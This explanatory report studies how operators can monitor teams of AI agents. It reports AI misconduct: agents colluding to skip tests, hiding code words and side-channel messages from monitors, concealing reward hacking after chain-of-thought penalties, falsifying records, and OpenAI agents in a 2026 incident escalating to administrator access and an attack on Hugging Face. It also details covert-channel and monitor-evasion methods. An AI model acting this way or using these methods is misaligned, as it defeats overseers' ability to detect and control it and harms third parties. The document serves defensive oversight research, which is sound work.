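If a message raises the receiver's accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent and the sentinel's from 50 to 60, the gap is 30 percentage points. Odd wording that tells the receiver nothing extra produces no gap. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to reason in private code words while it kept track of coin flips. This reasoning raised the model's accuracy by 52 percentage points, but a sentinel without the code words got only about 8 per cent of that benefit. In another, they trained a model to convey information through the tone of its summaries, which anyone could pick up. The sentinel benefited at least as much as the trained model, so there was no positive gap.

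This test is clearer than comparing the receiver's performance before and after paraphrasing. If performance falls, the paraphraser may only have removed useful content, and if it doesn't, the code may have survived. Anwar and colleagues also used the gap to train a better paraphraser, rewarding it for reducing the gap without changing the receiver's answers. On the coin task, it nearly eliminated the gap by putting the reasoning into words the sentinel could use. On a board, such a paraphraser would translate shorthand for the monitor and leave the agents able to work.

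However, a positive gap does not show intent to hide a message, because innocent shorthand also helps insiders more than outsiders. An operator could ask the agents to explain their terms, give the explanation to the sentinel and repeat the test. If the gap closes, the cause was probably shorthand, and the sentinel now has a glossary. If the gap remains, the explanation was incomplete or false, and someone should investigate.

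In the password example, the operator could show the entry "park 4" to a copy of the tester and to a sentinel, both in a sandbox. The copy marks test 4 as passed, while the sentinel can't interpret the entry. The coder explains that "park" means "postpone". Given that explanation, the sentinel postpones the test but the copy still marks it as passed, so the explanation doesn't match how the tester uses the word. The operator would detect this mismatch only by testing the right task and seeing the effect during the test, so an entry that took effect a week later could go undetected.

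## Communication that never passes through the workspace

A monitor that can decode every entry on a board still misses messages the agents exchange elsewhere. *COLOSSEUM* gave two agents a private channel, but agents doing real work may find one in the files, databases and machines they share. Any such route outside the workspace is a side channel. Security researchers have studied these routes since the 1970s, mostly out of concern that programs would leak secrets, and many of their methods apply to teams of agents.

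### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives confidential data to a program that someone else owns. The program needs the data to do its job, but the customer wants to be sure that the program can't pass any of the data to its owner. Lampson listed seven ways it might. The program could store the data until the owner next called it, write the data to a permanent or a temporary file, send the owner a message, or hide information in the bill, since the owner gets a copy. Less obviously, it could signal through the locks that stop one program from writing to a file while another reads it, or vary how heavily it loaded the machine while another program measured the changes in speed.

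Lampson also pointed out that leaks are harder to notice than bad work, because a program that does its job badly gives the customer incorrect output as evidence, while a leak generally leaves none. Failures of coverage on a board are similarly hard to notice.

The simplest solution is to forbid a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson considered this impractical, since even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. Instead, he proposed confining every untrusted program that a confined program calls. For agents, this rule covers their tools and any subagents they start. Cutting off an agent's internet access achieves little if the agent can start a subagent that still has it.

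Masking, another of Lampson's rules, takes control of a channel away from the program. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from published prices, and the owner could accept or reject it. Similarly, the software that runs a board could set the time, order and format of entries, so that agents control only the text.

### Storage channels and timing channels

In a storage channel, one program changes something that another can inspect, such as a file's contents, its name or whether it is locked. In a timing channel, one program affects how long another program's operations take, for example by keeping a shared machine busy. Lampson called only routes such as system load "covert", but later researchers use "covert channel" for both types.

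A programmer's account on Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, describes a demonstration in which text typed into one process appeared a little later in another, with occasional wrong characters. A suitable code can correct such errors. The programmer concluded that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel". Agents may likewise be able to communicate through anything that one can change and another can observe, so a board's coverage depends on everything else in their environment.

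According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that designers could close storage channels with little loss of efficiency, while closing a channel such as system load would carry a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

Storage channels are a more urgent problem than timing channels with language model agents, because a writable file can hold whole sentences. One agent can leave instructions there that another reads like any other text. A timing channel usually carries much less information, and both agents have to follow the same scheme. Timing channels still matter, though, because agents that write code can use it to detect timing differences they couldn't notice themselves.

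### Finding what the agents share

An operator can't close or watch a route without knowing that it exists. Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, published a systematic way to look for them in 1983:

1. List every resource that more than one program can reach, and split it into attributes. A program that can't read a file may still be able to see its size or whether it is locked.
2. For each attribute, mark which operations can change it and which can observe it.
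3. Add indirect observations. If a report draws on a database, someone who reads the report also learns something about the database. Repeat this step until it adds no new marks.
4. Set aside every attribute that lacks either kind of mark.
5. Decide whether each remaining attribute offers a usable channel and estimate how fast it could be. Then block it, add noise to it or ignore it.

A usable storage channel also requires some way for the two sides to start communicating and stay synchronized. The matrix doesn't show whether they have one, so judging this takes imagination and knowledge of the system. In Kemmerer's example, a small file system with eight operations, five attributes had both kinds of mark, and two of those were potential channels.

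One of Kemmerer's rules was to dismiss a channel if the two programs were already allowed to communicate directly. Agents that share a board are always allowed to communicate, so under this rule the operator would dismiss every channel between them. For a board, the operator should instead dismiss a channel only if the monitor also reads it.

Suppose the planner, coder and tester from the password example share a board, a file store and a test database, all on one machine. The table has one column per agent instead of one per operation.

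| Shared resource | Planner | Coder | Tester | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries on the board | Change, observe | Change, observe | Change, observe | Leaves it open, since the monitor reads it |
| Source code | Observe | Change, observe | Observe | Logs it: keeps every version for the monitor to read |
| Records in the test database | None | Change, observe | Change, observe | Closes it: gives the coder and tester separate copies |
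| Test report that a program compiles from the database | Observe | Change indirectly | Change indirectly | Logs it |
| Coding guidelines | Observe | Observe | Observe | Nothing, since no agent can change them |
| Speed of the shared machine | Change, observe | Change, observe | Change, observe | Limits it: caps the load from each agent |

The source code row covers the earlier example, where the coder put its request to skip test 4 in a comment. The operator can't close that route because the tester needs the code, so the monitor has to read both the code and the board.

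The test report shows why indirect observations matter. No agent can write to the report, but the coder and tester can both change the database behind it, and either could use those changes to send information to the planner.

A route exists wherever one agent can change a resource that another can observe. By this definition, this small team has 18 routes: 6 through the board, 6 through the speed of the machine, and 2 each through the code, database and report. Twelve routes therefore bypass the board, although the agents may never use most of them.

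Closing a route can also be less effective than it seems. After the operator separates the databases, the tester still runs the coder's program against its own copy of the database, so the coder can affect those records, and the report, through the code. To catch this, the operator has to recheck the indirect observations after each change.

Kemmerer warned that applying the method to a written description of a system can't reveal every channel, and he recommended repeating the analysis on the code. He also assumed that only one process is active at a time, whereas agents often run in parallel and can create new shared files as they work.

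*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of privacy leaks, offers a starting point for the rows. It lists seven places where information leaves an agent's private context: the final output, messages to other agents, the instructions sent to a tool, the results the tool returns, shared memory, visible reasoning and logs, and the files or other products an agent creates. A board would normally cover only the messages and the shared memory. The list doesn't include timing, so an operator would have to add it.

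### How slow is slow enough

In 1985, the US Defense Department published criteria for evaluating secure computers, usually called the Orange Book. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* accepts that some slow channels are too deeply built into a system to remove at a reasonable cost. The table converts the chapter's thresholds into daily totals.

| Rate of the channel | Guideline | Amount in 24 hours |
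|---|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | Too high for a system to count as secure | Over 1.08 megabytes |
| Under 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings | Up to 86,400 bits, or 10.8 kilobytes |
| Over 0.1 bits per second | The system should be able to audit its use where possible | Over 1.08 kilobytes |

The guideline uses 100 bits per second because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. Timing channels could be much faster in theory. Kemmerer calculated that one could carry at most 6,369 bits per second on an idealised machine with no interference from other programs.

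At six characters per word, 10.8 kilobytes is about 1,800 words. Agents that run for five days could exchange 9,000 words through a channel within the acceptable limit. Even a channel just slow enough to escape auditing could carry about 180 words a day, enough for a set of instructions.

In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, Proctor and Neumann (1992) objected to the thresholds. They doubted that many security officers care only about how quickly secrets leak, rather than whether they leak at all. In one of their examples, a noisy channel carries only a millionth of a usable bit per second but would still reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question in about 12 days. They accepted that a slow channel is tolerable if the information stops being secret before it leaks.

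By the same reasoning, an operator could set the limit according to how long the agents will run. To keep the total below one bit over five days, the rate would have to stay below about 2.3 millionths of a bit per second, which in practice is almost the same as closing the channel.

A channel with a very low average rate can still deliver a short message. Engineers usually measure a channel by its capacity, the rate it can sustain over the long run. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a channel in which the first bit takes one unit of time and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. After n bits, the average rate is n / (2ⁿ − 1), which approaches zero as n grows, so the capacity is zero. But the channel delivers its first four bits without error in 15 units of time.

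Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed an additional limit for short messages, which specifies how many bits may get through, in what time and how accurately. This limit suits agents better than a capacity limit because the operator can base it on the shortest signal that would be useful to the agents.

### When one bit is enough

Limiting how fast agents can communicate outside the workspace protects large secrets better than it prevents coordination. At one bit per second, copying a one-gigabyte database would take more than 250 years. But if two agents have already agreed on a plan, one needs to send only one bit to tell the other whether to go ahead, and 10 bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 plans they both know.

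Schroeder de Witt (2026) makes a related argument about leaks in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*. An ordinary program doesn't favor one part of a confidential record over another, but a strategic agent could use a slow channel to send the most damaging fact in it, such as whether someone has a particular diagnosis. If the sender and receiver already know which fact matters, the channel only has to carry the answer, so limiting the number of bits doesn't limit the harm.

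Such a limit would still work if at least one of three conditions held:

- The sender doesn't choose strategically what to send.
- The two sides lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The channel can carry less information than that fact contains.

Ordinary limits often meet the condition on information when the harm requires leaking a large amount of data, but rarely when leaking a yes-or-no answer is enough, because that answer contains at most one bit.

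The condition on shared knowledge is also doubtful for agents that run on the same model, because they have so much in common. But sharing a model may not be enough for agents to agree on a scheme. Schroeder de Witt cites preliminary work in which independent agents' ability to do so seemed to depend on shared files, repeated contact and common knowledge. A board can provide all three, so agents could agree on a plan through innocent-looking entries and use a side channel only for the signal to start.

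Schroeder de Witt doubts that anyone can close every channel between capable agents and recommends designing systems to limit the harm from any that remain. In the online shop, trying an expired reset link before each release would limit the harm no matter how the coder and tester had agreed to skip test 4. Such checks are probably the best protection against very short signals, but they work only for harms the operator has thought to check for.

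### Isolating agents in practice

Agents in separate containers, which are walled-off environments for running software, may be able to communicate over a shared network, even if operators assume they can't. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 setups for evaluating agents, drawn from 15 public code repositories. With the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent, two containers joined the same network, and three newly generated test values passed intact from one to the other. Disabling the receiver's network blocked the transfer but still let programs run inside the container. Harbor, an evaluation tool, puts each project on its own network, and a similar transfer failed there.

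Some possible routes for communication didn't depend on a network between containers. One scoring program gave each attempt its own results file but reused the same working folder, so one attempt could overwrite another's files. In a set of web tasks, agents had separate browser sessions but used the same websites and accounts, so one agent might see what another had saved.

The transfer tests didn't involve language models, and the researchers supplied the address of the other container. The results therefore show that a route existed, but not that an agent would have found it or how common such routes are.

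Wu and colleagues suggest a test in which operators create a new random value in one run and check whether another run can read it. They recommend testing successive runs as well as simultaneous ones, because a leftover file can connect agents that never ran at the same time. If the value doesn't get through, operators have ruled out only the routes they tried.

Complete separation would be more reliable. Proctor and Neumann describe a system with separate, unconnected hardware for each level of secrecy, so it can't have covert channels. But people then have to move data between the parts by hand, which is slow and can cause accidental leaks. The design also wastes capacity, because a busy part can't use an idle one's hardware. If ten agents each need a machine for a fifth of the time, they could in principle share two machines, but full separation requires ten.

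Lending out spare capacity according to demand creates a channel, because one program's demand affects what another receives. Proctor and Neumann suggest letting operators adjust the shares using only information that untrusted programs can't influence, such as a schedule the operators draw up before the agents start. They also recommend giving each level its own processors and sharing specially designed disks and network connections. The equivalent for agents would be to give each one its own machine and share only the board.

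If separate machines cost too much, the operator can make shared resources read-only or give each agent its own copy. Agents can't send messages through a document that none of them can change, or through a database that only one of them can see. But they also can't build directly on one another's work. Someone has to merge their changes, and each copy may go out of date while an agent is using it.

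Network access is harder to restrict, because agents can use any website that accepts uploads or comments as a shared store outside the operator's control. OpenAI's agents used a package repository and public wikis this way in 2026. Operators can turn the network off, as the evaluation framework Inspect does in the container templates it generates. They can also route traffic through a program that allows only approved sites and logs every request.

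Coding agents often need software libraries and documentation, which an operator can provide as read-only copies. If something is missing, the agents have a reason to look for it elsewhere. The agents in *AgentSpy* turned to an outside file-hosting site when their local file sharing broke, so keeping the approved routes working is part of the defence.

Rate limits and noise can slow the routes that remain, but they also slow honest work. If a board releases entries every ten minutes, agents can no longer signal through small differences in posting time. Each handover then waits five minutes on average, so a task with 20 handovers in a row takes 100 minutes longer.

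Moskowitz and Kang analysed how noise affects performance in a database where every user has to agree to an update, so one user's refusals could carry a signal to another. Suppose the system makes each of 15 users refuse at random 10 per cent of the time. By their formulas, the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit to about 0.15 bits per attempt, but an honest update takes nearly five attempts on average, and more than 200 if the refusal rate is raised to 30 per cent.

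Logging interferes least with the agents' work, and the Orange Book recommends it for channels that are impractical to remove. The log should cover every shared store and record who read an item as well as who changed it. Like the board's own log, it should be outside the agents' control, as Wu and colleagues recommend. The agents shouldn't be able to read it either, because a log of one agent's actions that another agent can read is itself a shared store. Searching the log for exact text will miss some of what agents pass on, because they often paraphrase it in messages, as *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* notes.

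## Errors, leaks and bad incentives that a shared workspace can add

Once an operator closes or logs the side channels, more of the team's communication goes through the board. That helps the monitor, but a mistake, a patient's medical record or a plan to cheat can then reach every agent that reads the board.

### How errors spread

Every agent may read a false statement posted on a shared board, whereas one sent in a direct message reaches a single agent unless that agent passes it on. *The Future is Agentic* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, adds that later agents take in the same error again when they read a shared store. A busy board will probably contain at least one error. For example, if 2 per cent of entries are wrong, independently of one another, a board with 50 entries has a 64 per cent chance of containing one or more.

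*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of giving a factual error to one agent with that of giving it to all of them. The study used question-answering teams built from three Qwen models in six arrangements, such as debates and votes. Errors in the input that all the agents shared lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while errors given to only one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was shared.

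These errors were in the task's own materials. Agents may be more sceptical of another agent's post than of those materials, so a false board entry could do less damage.

Agents can sometimes correct a false entry from what they already know. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* tested 20 models and contaminated all of them to some degree, but the models tended to correct false facts that conflicted with their training. False preferences persisted. Many entries on a working board are about the current project, such as how long a reset link lasts, and the model's training won't have covered them.

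Filters can miss such errors too. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) gives the example of a stored note that Alice graduated in 2015 when the year in the source is 2012. The wrong date is just as relevant, new and recent as the right one, so a filter that scores those qualities can't distinguish the two dates. The paper proposes checking whether the source supports an entry before storing it. On a board, a program could compare an entry with the file or test result that its author cites.

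An entry that is true in one setting can also mislead an agent working in another. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) study how one user's entries can unintentionally contaminate another's work. In the online shop, the coder might post that reset links last 24 hours, which is true only on the test server, and another agent might apply it to the live site. Agents therefore need to state where each entry applies.

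Biases spread through stored records as well. *Memory Contagion* (2026) studied agents that inherit memories shaped by a biased evaluator, such as one that favours longer answers. The agents' behaviour changed measurably when only 20 per cent of the memories were biased. The paper reports no safe threshold, although a lower level might be harmless. One bias had its largest effect when 80 per cent of the memories carried it and a smaller effect when all of them did, so operators can't assume that harm is proportional to the number of biased entries.

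A correction to the board can be mistaken for a duplicate, because it usually resembles the entry it replaces. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested their own commercial memory service, MemClaw. Its filter for near-duplicates could reject a contradictory entry before it reached the program that resolves contradictions, leaving the old entry in place. In all 50 test cases, however, the researchers could trace a four-step chain of derived entries back to the right authors. An operator would need to do this to find everything built on a mistake.

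It can be hard to tell which agent caused a problem. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function and then tried to identify that agent from changes in the team's output. Comparing each agent's output with its normal output identified the disabled agent 43 per cent of the time. Subtracting the change each agent had inherited from others raised this to 77 per cent. The same calculation on a board would require a record of what each agent had read.

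### Four attacks in Terrarium

In Terrarium, Nakamura and colleagues studied errors and leaks that someone causes on purpose. Agents discuss a task on one or more boards and then act. Researchers can inspect every post and compare the outcome with a score for the whole team. There are three scenarios:

- In meeting scheduling, ten agents arrange 15 meetings, each with up to four people. Every agent knows only its own preferences, and some meetings require travel between buildings.
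- In smart homes, eight agents choose when to run household appliances, trying to keep the neighbourhood's demand within its renewable supply.
- In personal assistants, six agents choose party outfits that suit each person's colour preferences and match or avoid their friends' colours.

Nakamura and colleagues tested teams running on GPT-4.1-mini, using a scale where 100 is the best result the researchers could find. The teams scored 81.8 in meeting scheduling, 65.4 in smart homes and 61.0 in personal assistants. The researchers then used the same model to test four attacks on the meeting task.

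| Attack | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An agent asks another for private information | Accuracy of what it obtained | 100% |
| One member of the team works against the others | Team score, 81.8 without an attack | 81.7 |
| An outsider tampers with the communication once, twice or three times | Team score, 81.8 without an attack | 80.8, 80.6 or 79.1 |
| An attacker fills the agents' context, the text they can process at once | Share of 30 runs that ended in an error | 100% |

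The effects on the team's score were small. Scores varied by roughly 5 to 10 points between runs, so chance could explain even the largest drop, 2.7 points. A loss of 0.1 points doesn't support the paper's claim that a single hostile agent can misalign the entire system, and Nakamura and colleagues themselves call the impact relatively weak when discussing the results.

The privacy attack succeeded even though the agent had instructions not to reveal anyone's private information, so such instructions are poor protection, at least with that model. An agent could also reveal the same information in a direct message, but a board can give more agents access to it.

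The attack filled the context with only a fraction of the tokens needed for the task itself, and it needed fewer as more agents took part. The system then stops with an error, so an operator would at least notice the failure. A board can also become too long without an attack. Nakamura and colleagues warn that putting everyone on one board could fill agents' contexts with irrelevant conversation and make the agents perform worse, though they didn't test this. Software can limit both problems by capping the length and number of each agent's posts and by showing agents only the entries they need.

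### Deciding who reads which board

Terrarium assigns agents to boards using a graph that connects each decision to the parts of the team's score it affects. Agents whose decisions affect the same part have a reason to coordinate, so they can share a board.

If the ten agents in the meeting task all use one board, each entry has nine other readers. If every meeting had its own board, an entry would have at most three other readers, but there would be 15 boards. The graph helps less with the smart homes. Every home affects the neighbourhood's total demand, so all eight agents have a reason to be on the same board.

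Smaller boards matter because agents often share more than they need to. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) describe a scheduling agent that produced a harmless appointment confirmation but sent a patient's full medical record to another agent. They tested five models on 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business. They counted a leak whenever private information appeared somewhere the task didn't require it, even if it stayed inside the system.

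| Where private information appeared | Share of multi-agent runs |
|---|---|
| Final output | 27.2% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| At least one of these | 68.9% |

Someone who checked only the final outputs would have missed leaks in 41.7 per cent of runs, or about three fifths of the runs with a leak. Single agents leaked in their final output more often than multi-agent systems, in 43.2 per cent of runs, so dividing the work reduced what outsiders saw. The models are old, and the rates may be different now. Shared memory had a lower leak rate than direct messages, so the results don't show that boards leak more.

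Splitting up the boards makes monitoring harder, mainly because the monitor has to connect what happens on different boards. Software can copy all 15 boards into one log that the agents can't read, so the monitor needn't look in more places. However, an agent that belongs to two boards can carry private information or a plan from one to the other, and both conversations would look ordinary to a monitor that checks each board separately.

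The combined log creates another privacy risk, because anyone who gains access to it can read everything. For routine monitoring, an operator could replace names and account numbers with consistent placeholders, so that the monitor can still follow the same person across boards. The operator could let investigators see the originals only when they have a specific reason.

Access rules also have to cover every way of reading an entry. MemClaw can restrict an entry to one agent, a team or a customer's whole organisation. Margalit and colleagues found that an agent could bypass the agent and team restrictions by requesting an entry by its identifier, because the software checked only which customer the agent belonged to. They fixed the fault during the study. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes another test in which a search of a pooled store returned one user's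 entries to another. Using separate stores prevented this, and so did checking who owned each entry, either during the search or before the agent received the result.

Sharing too little can also cause problems. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao et al., 2026) tested scheduling agents from seven model families that couldn't see one another's calendars. Agents that stayed silent to protect privacy could deprive the others of information they needed to divide the inconvenience fairly. But teams that communicated more didn't reliably reach better schedules. The best rule is probably to share specific facts, such as "Tuesday afternoon would be difficult", but not the private reasons for them, such as a medical appointment.

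### A place to organise

A board can help colluding agents agree on a plan and check that their partners are following it, both of which collusion requires. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) includes shared memory and persistent chat among the features that make collusion easier.

Container shipping companies, for example, signalled future price rises through public announcements. Regulators could read the announcements as easily as competitors could, but the announcements still helped the companies coordinate. The European Commission had the companies stop publishing price intentions that they weren't committed to.

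An operator can give the monitor more information than the agents get. If several agents are reviewing the same code, for example, the board could hide each agent's score from the others until all of them have submitted one. The monitor would see each score immediately, but the reviewers couldn't adjust their scores to match one another's. This works only where agents don't need one another's intermediate results.

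Harmful plans can also outlast the agents that made them. The survey of memory security describes agents that were given harmful goals by researchers and could store those goals for a later agent to pursue, even one that ran on a different model. When the researchers turned off the memory feature, some agents used shared files instead. Shutting down an agent is therefore not enough to stop a harmful plan if its replacement inherits the board. Agents can also organise without being set up as a team, as the OpenAI agents did on message boards in 2026 when they were supposed to be working separately.

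### Penalising what agents write

An operator who finds collusive entries may want to train agents to stop writing them, but the agents may then keep colluding without recording it. In *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers included a monitor's judgement of a model's chain of thought in the training reward. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour, but with more, the model learned to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat.

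Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar effect in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. A penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning.

According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent during the run, while features of the model's solutions that suggested reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

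If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. Mentioned shortcuts would have fallen from 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the model's behavior had improved, even though it was taking more shortcuts.

In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, though two small runs aren't enough to estimate how large the effect would usually be.

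Applying this result to boards is an inference, because Google studied one model's chain of thought. An agent that can cheat alone might stop posting about it, as Google's model stopped mentioning some shortcuts. But an agent that needs help still has to ask for it. If training penalised the coder for asking the tester to skip test 4, the coder might learn to disguise the request or send it through a side channel, and either would make the request harder for the monitor to detect.

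Operators can use alarms to block actions and start investigations while keeping the alarms out of the training reward. They can then penalise the misconduct itself when a separate check finds it, such as a test showing that an expired reset link still works. Agents may learn to pass that check without fixing the fault, so operators should keep some checks out of training. Operators should also be careful about telling agents why the monitor blocked an entry, since models have learned hidden signalling from feedback in their prompts.

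### Borrowing from the rules against cartels

Companies that fix prices have a strong reason to hide the evidence, so competition authorities have had to develop methods that work despite concealment. Idowu and colleagues review the methods used against human collusion and suggest equivalents for AI agents. They did no experiments, so their suggestions still need testing.

Sanctions are the simplest method. An operator could reduce an agent's score, remove its access to tools or shared memory, or exclude it from the team. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to collude. Collusion fell sharply when the programs lost points for charging more than the market average, and almost disappeared when the penalty was large.

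That penalty applied to the price, which was the harmful conduct itself. Idowu and colleagues also suggest rejecting collusive text and making the agent rewrite it. This looks riskier given Google's experience, because the agent might learn to express the same plan differently.

Leniency gives colluders a reason to report one another. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing its cartel with other European truck makers to the authorities. Similarly, the first agent to report collusion and supply evidence could escape the penalty and keep its reward, while later reports would earn less.

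The reward for reporting collusion has to be large enough to encourage reports but small enough that agents can't profit by colluding in order to report. Under the earlier scoring system, an agent gets 8 points for honest work and 10 for colluding, minus 5 if caught. If the monitor catches a colluding pair one time in five, each agent can expect 9 points from colluding, so the first to report has a reason to do so if it ends up with more than 9. But if it ends up with more than 11, the two can beat honest work by colluding repeatedly and taking turns to report. With 12 points for the one that reports and 5 for the other, they average 8.5. Idowu and colleagues warn about this kind of abuse, and about agents filing false reports against competitors.

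A board with reliable attribution would make an agent's reports easier to verify, because the agent could point to specific entries in a log it can't alter. Those entries are much better evidence than the agent's own account of what happened. The board would be less useful for verifying reports of collusion that took place elsewhere.

Sanctions and leniency both depend on agents responding to incentives, and the comparison with companies is weakest here. A company can change its behaviour after reading about a competitor's fine, but a deployed model whose weights don't change learns nothing lasting from losing a point. An operator can copy or restart an agent, or alter its model slightly, and it isn't clear whether the new version should inherit the old one's penalties.

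Idowu and colleagues also point out that agents may collude without any internal representation of doing so. Unlike an executive, who usually knows that a secret price agreement exists, two agents may have learned to favour each other during training and have nothing to confess. Even when an investigator can prove which agent wrote an entry, the cause may lie with the company that trained the model, the one that deployed it or the one that put the agents together. Penalties and deterrence may therefore work better on those companies than on agents.

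Independent oversight depends less on the agents' information and incentives. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team responsible for agents' performance not set the thresholds for detecting collusion, since it would have a reason to avoid alarms that slow the work. They propose separate monitoring agents with no stake in the task, random audits and outside reviews. The monitoring agents could also miss problems or collude with the agents they oversee, so people would still need to check some of their decisions.

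The measures can also interfere with one another. Restricting what agents may post makes it harder for them to organise on the board, but it can also prevent an honest agent from reporting a problem. An operator can avoid this by giving each agent a channel to the monitor that other agents cannot read or block.

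## The message boards that OpenAI agents built in 2026

OpenAI meant the agents that set up message boards in 2026 to work alone, so they had no approved way to talk to one another and no obvious way to reach a monitor. Their boards are the largest known record of real agents coordinating in text that people can read.

Most of the evidence comes from two accounts published in August 2026. One is OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The other is by Wijk and colleagues, from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research, who worked on OpenAI's premises to study the agents' behaviour. OpenAI set the dates that their investigation covered, agreed its seven questions with them and could redact non-public information. The investigators accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

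### From a missing file to an attack

On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a protein database that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note in a package repository, a store of software that OpenAI provided so that agents could install what they needed: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

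In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission, but the activity continued. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the repository while working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced it to the evaluation and found that agents were using the repository as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run.

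Heavy traffic from the agents brought the repository down late on July 4. Responders discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the repository offline and removed the shared login. On July 6 they switched to a fresh copy, which wiped all the messages. According to OpenAI, the incident response leaders did not know at the time that the board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered.

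OpenAI restarted the evaluations on July 7. The first agents in the investigators' data began at about 21:00 UTC, and by 16:01 the next day agents had found a new way to leave messages in the repository. At about 23:00, an agent that considered its task impossible asked for ideas, starting what became the main board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

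Wijk and colleagues found that within four hours the agents had a universal way to cheat. They could have submitted the answers and received full marks, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read the transcripts of their reasoning and actions and disqualify them. OpenAI ran no such check. The agents spent days on joint projects to fool the supposed scorer, and one of these led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they hoped to find clues about the scorer.

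On July 10, an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on the board. Early the next day it got a Hugging Face server to reveal private data, and by the afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's machines. They ran code on 41 of them and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

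About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

### How much of the communication the board captured

OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned communication that went through the repository. Wijk and colleagues' observations were consistent with this, although they didn't investigate it carefully. The estimate excludes messages that didn't go through the repository. Agents also shared files through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets, but this was probably a small minority of the communication.

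Coverage was therefore high, even though nobody had designed the board or required agents to use it. Agents probably stayed on it because the other agents were there. But if the 70,000 messages and files on the board were 95 per cent of the total, about 3,700 more went elsewhere, and a single message can pass on a stolen password.

To judge coverage, the investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts for signs of other channels. They missed one, which they found later while looking for agents that had tried to delete messages. OpenAI could have spotted the main risk before the runs began by using a shared resource matrix, which would have listed the repository as something every agent could both change and observe.

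Transcripts can be misleading too if the sample is small. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The final set covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The investigators discovered only with this larger set that agents had falsified some of their records.

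### Readable words with unclear meanings

Most ordinary messages on the board used recognisable English words but were so terse that an outsider could easily miss the point. The first message on the main board ended with "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent that wrote it meant that no other part of the program used the output of the flaw it had to exploit, so the agent needed another approach. Other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once, perhaps because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

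The investigators were slow to understand some of the terms agents used on the board. They thought "PHASEONE", which appeared often, was a stage in a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Agents called themselves "poisoned" when they had seen an answer obtained by cheating and expected the scorer to disqualify them. The investigators never worked out what some other phrases meant.

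To interpret a message, the investigators usually needed the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read it. After their second visit, they had the full contents of the main board but only a minority of the transcripts, and they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was.

Files were harder to read than messages. More than a million of the board's roughly 1.2 million entries were pieces of files. The investigators identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 (77 per cent). The others were incomplete or corrupted. The investigators had time to run or inspect only a small share of the decoded files, so they could have missed something important in the rest.

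### Tracing messages to their authors

Agents could post under any name, but the investigators could still trace nearly all the messages by using the agents' transcripts rather than the board itself. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for each one's author. They found the agent and the exact action for 93 messages, and a likely agent for another six.

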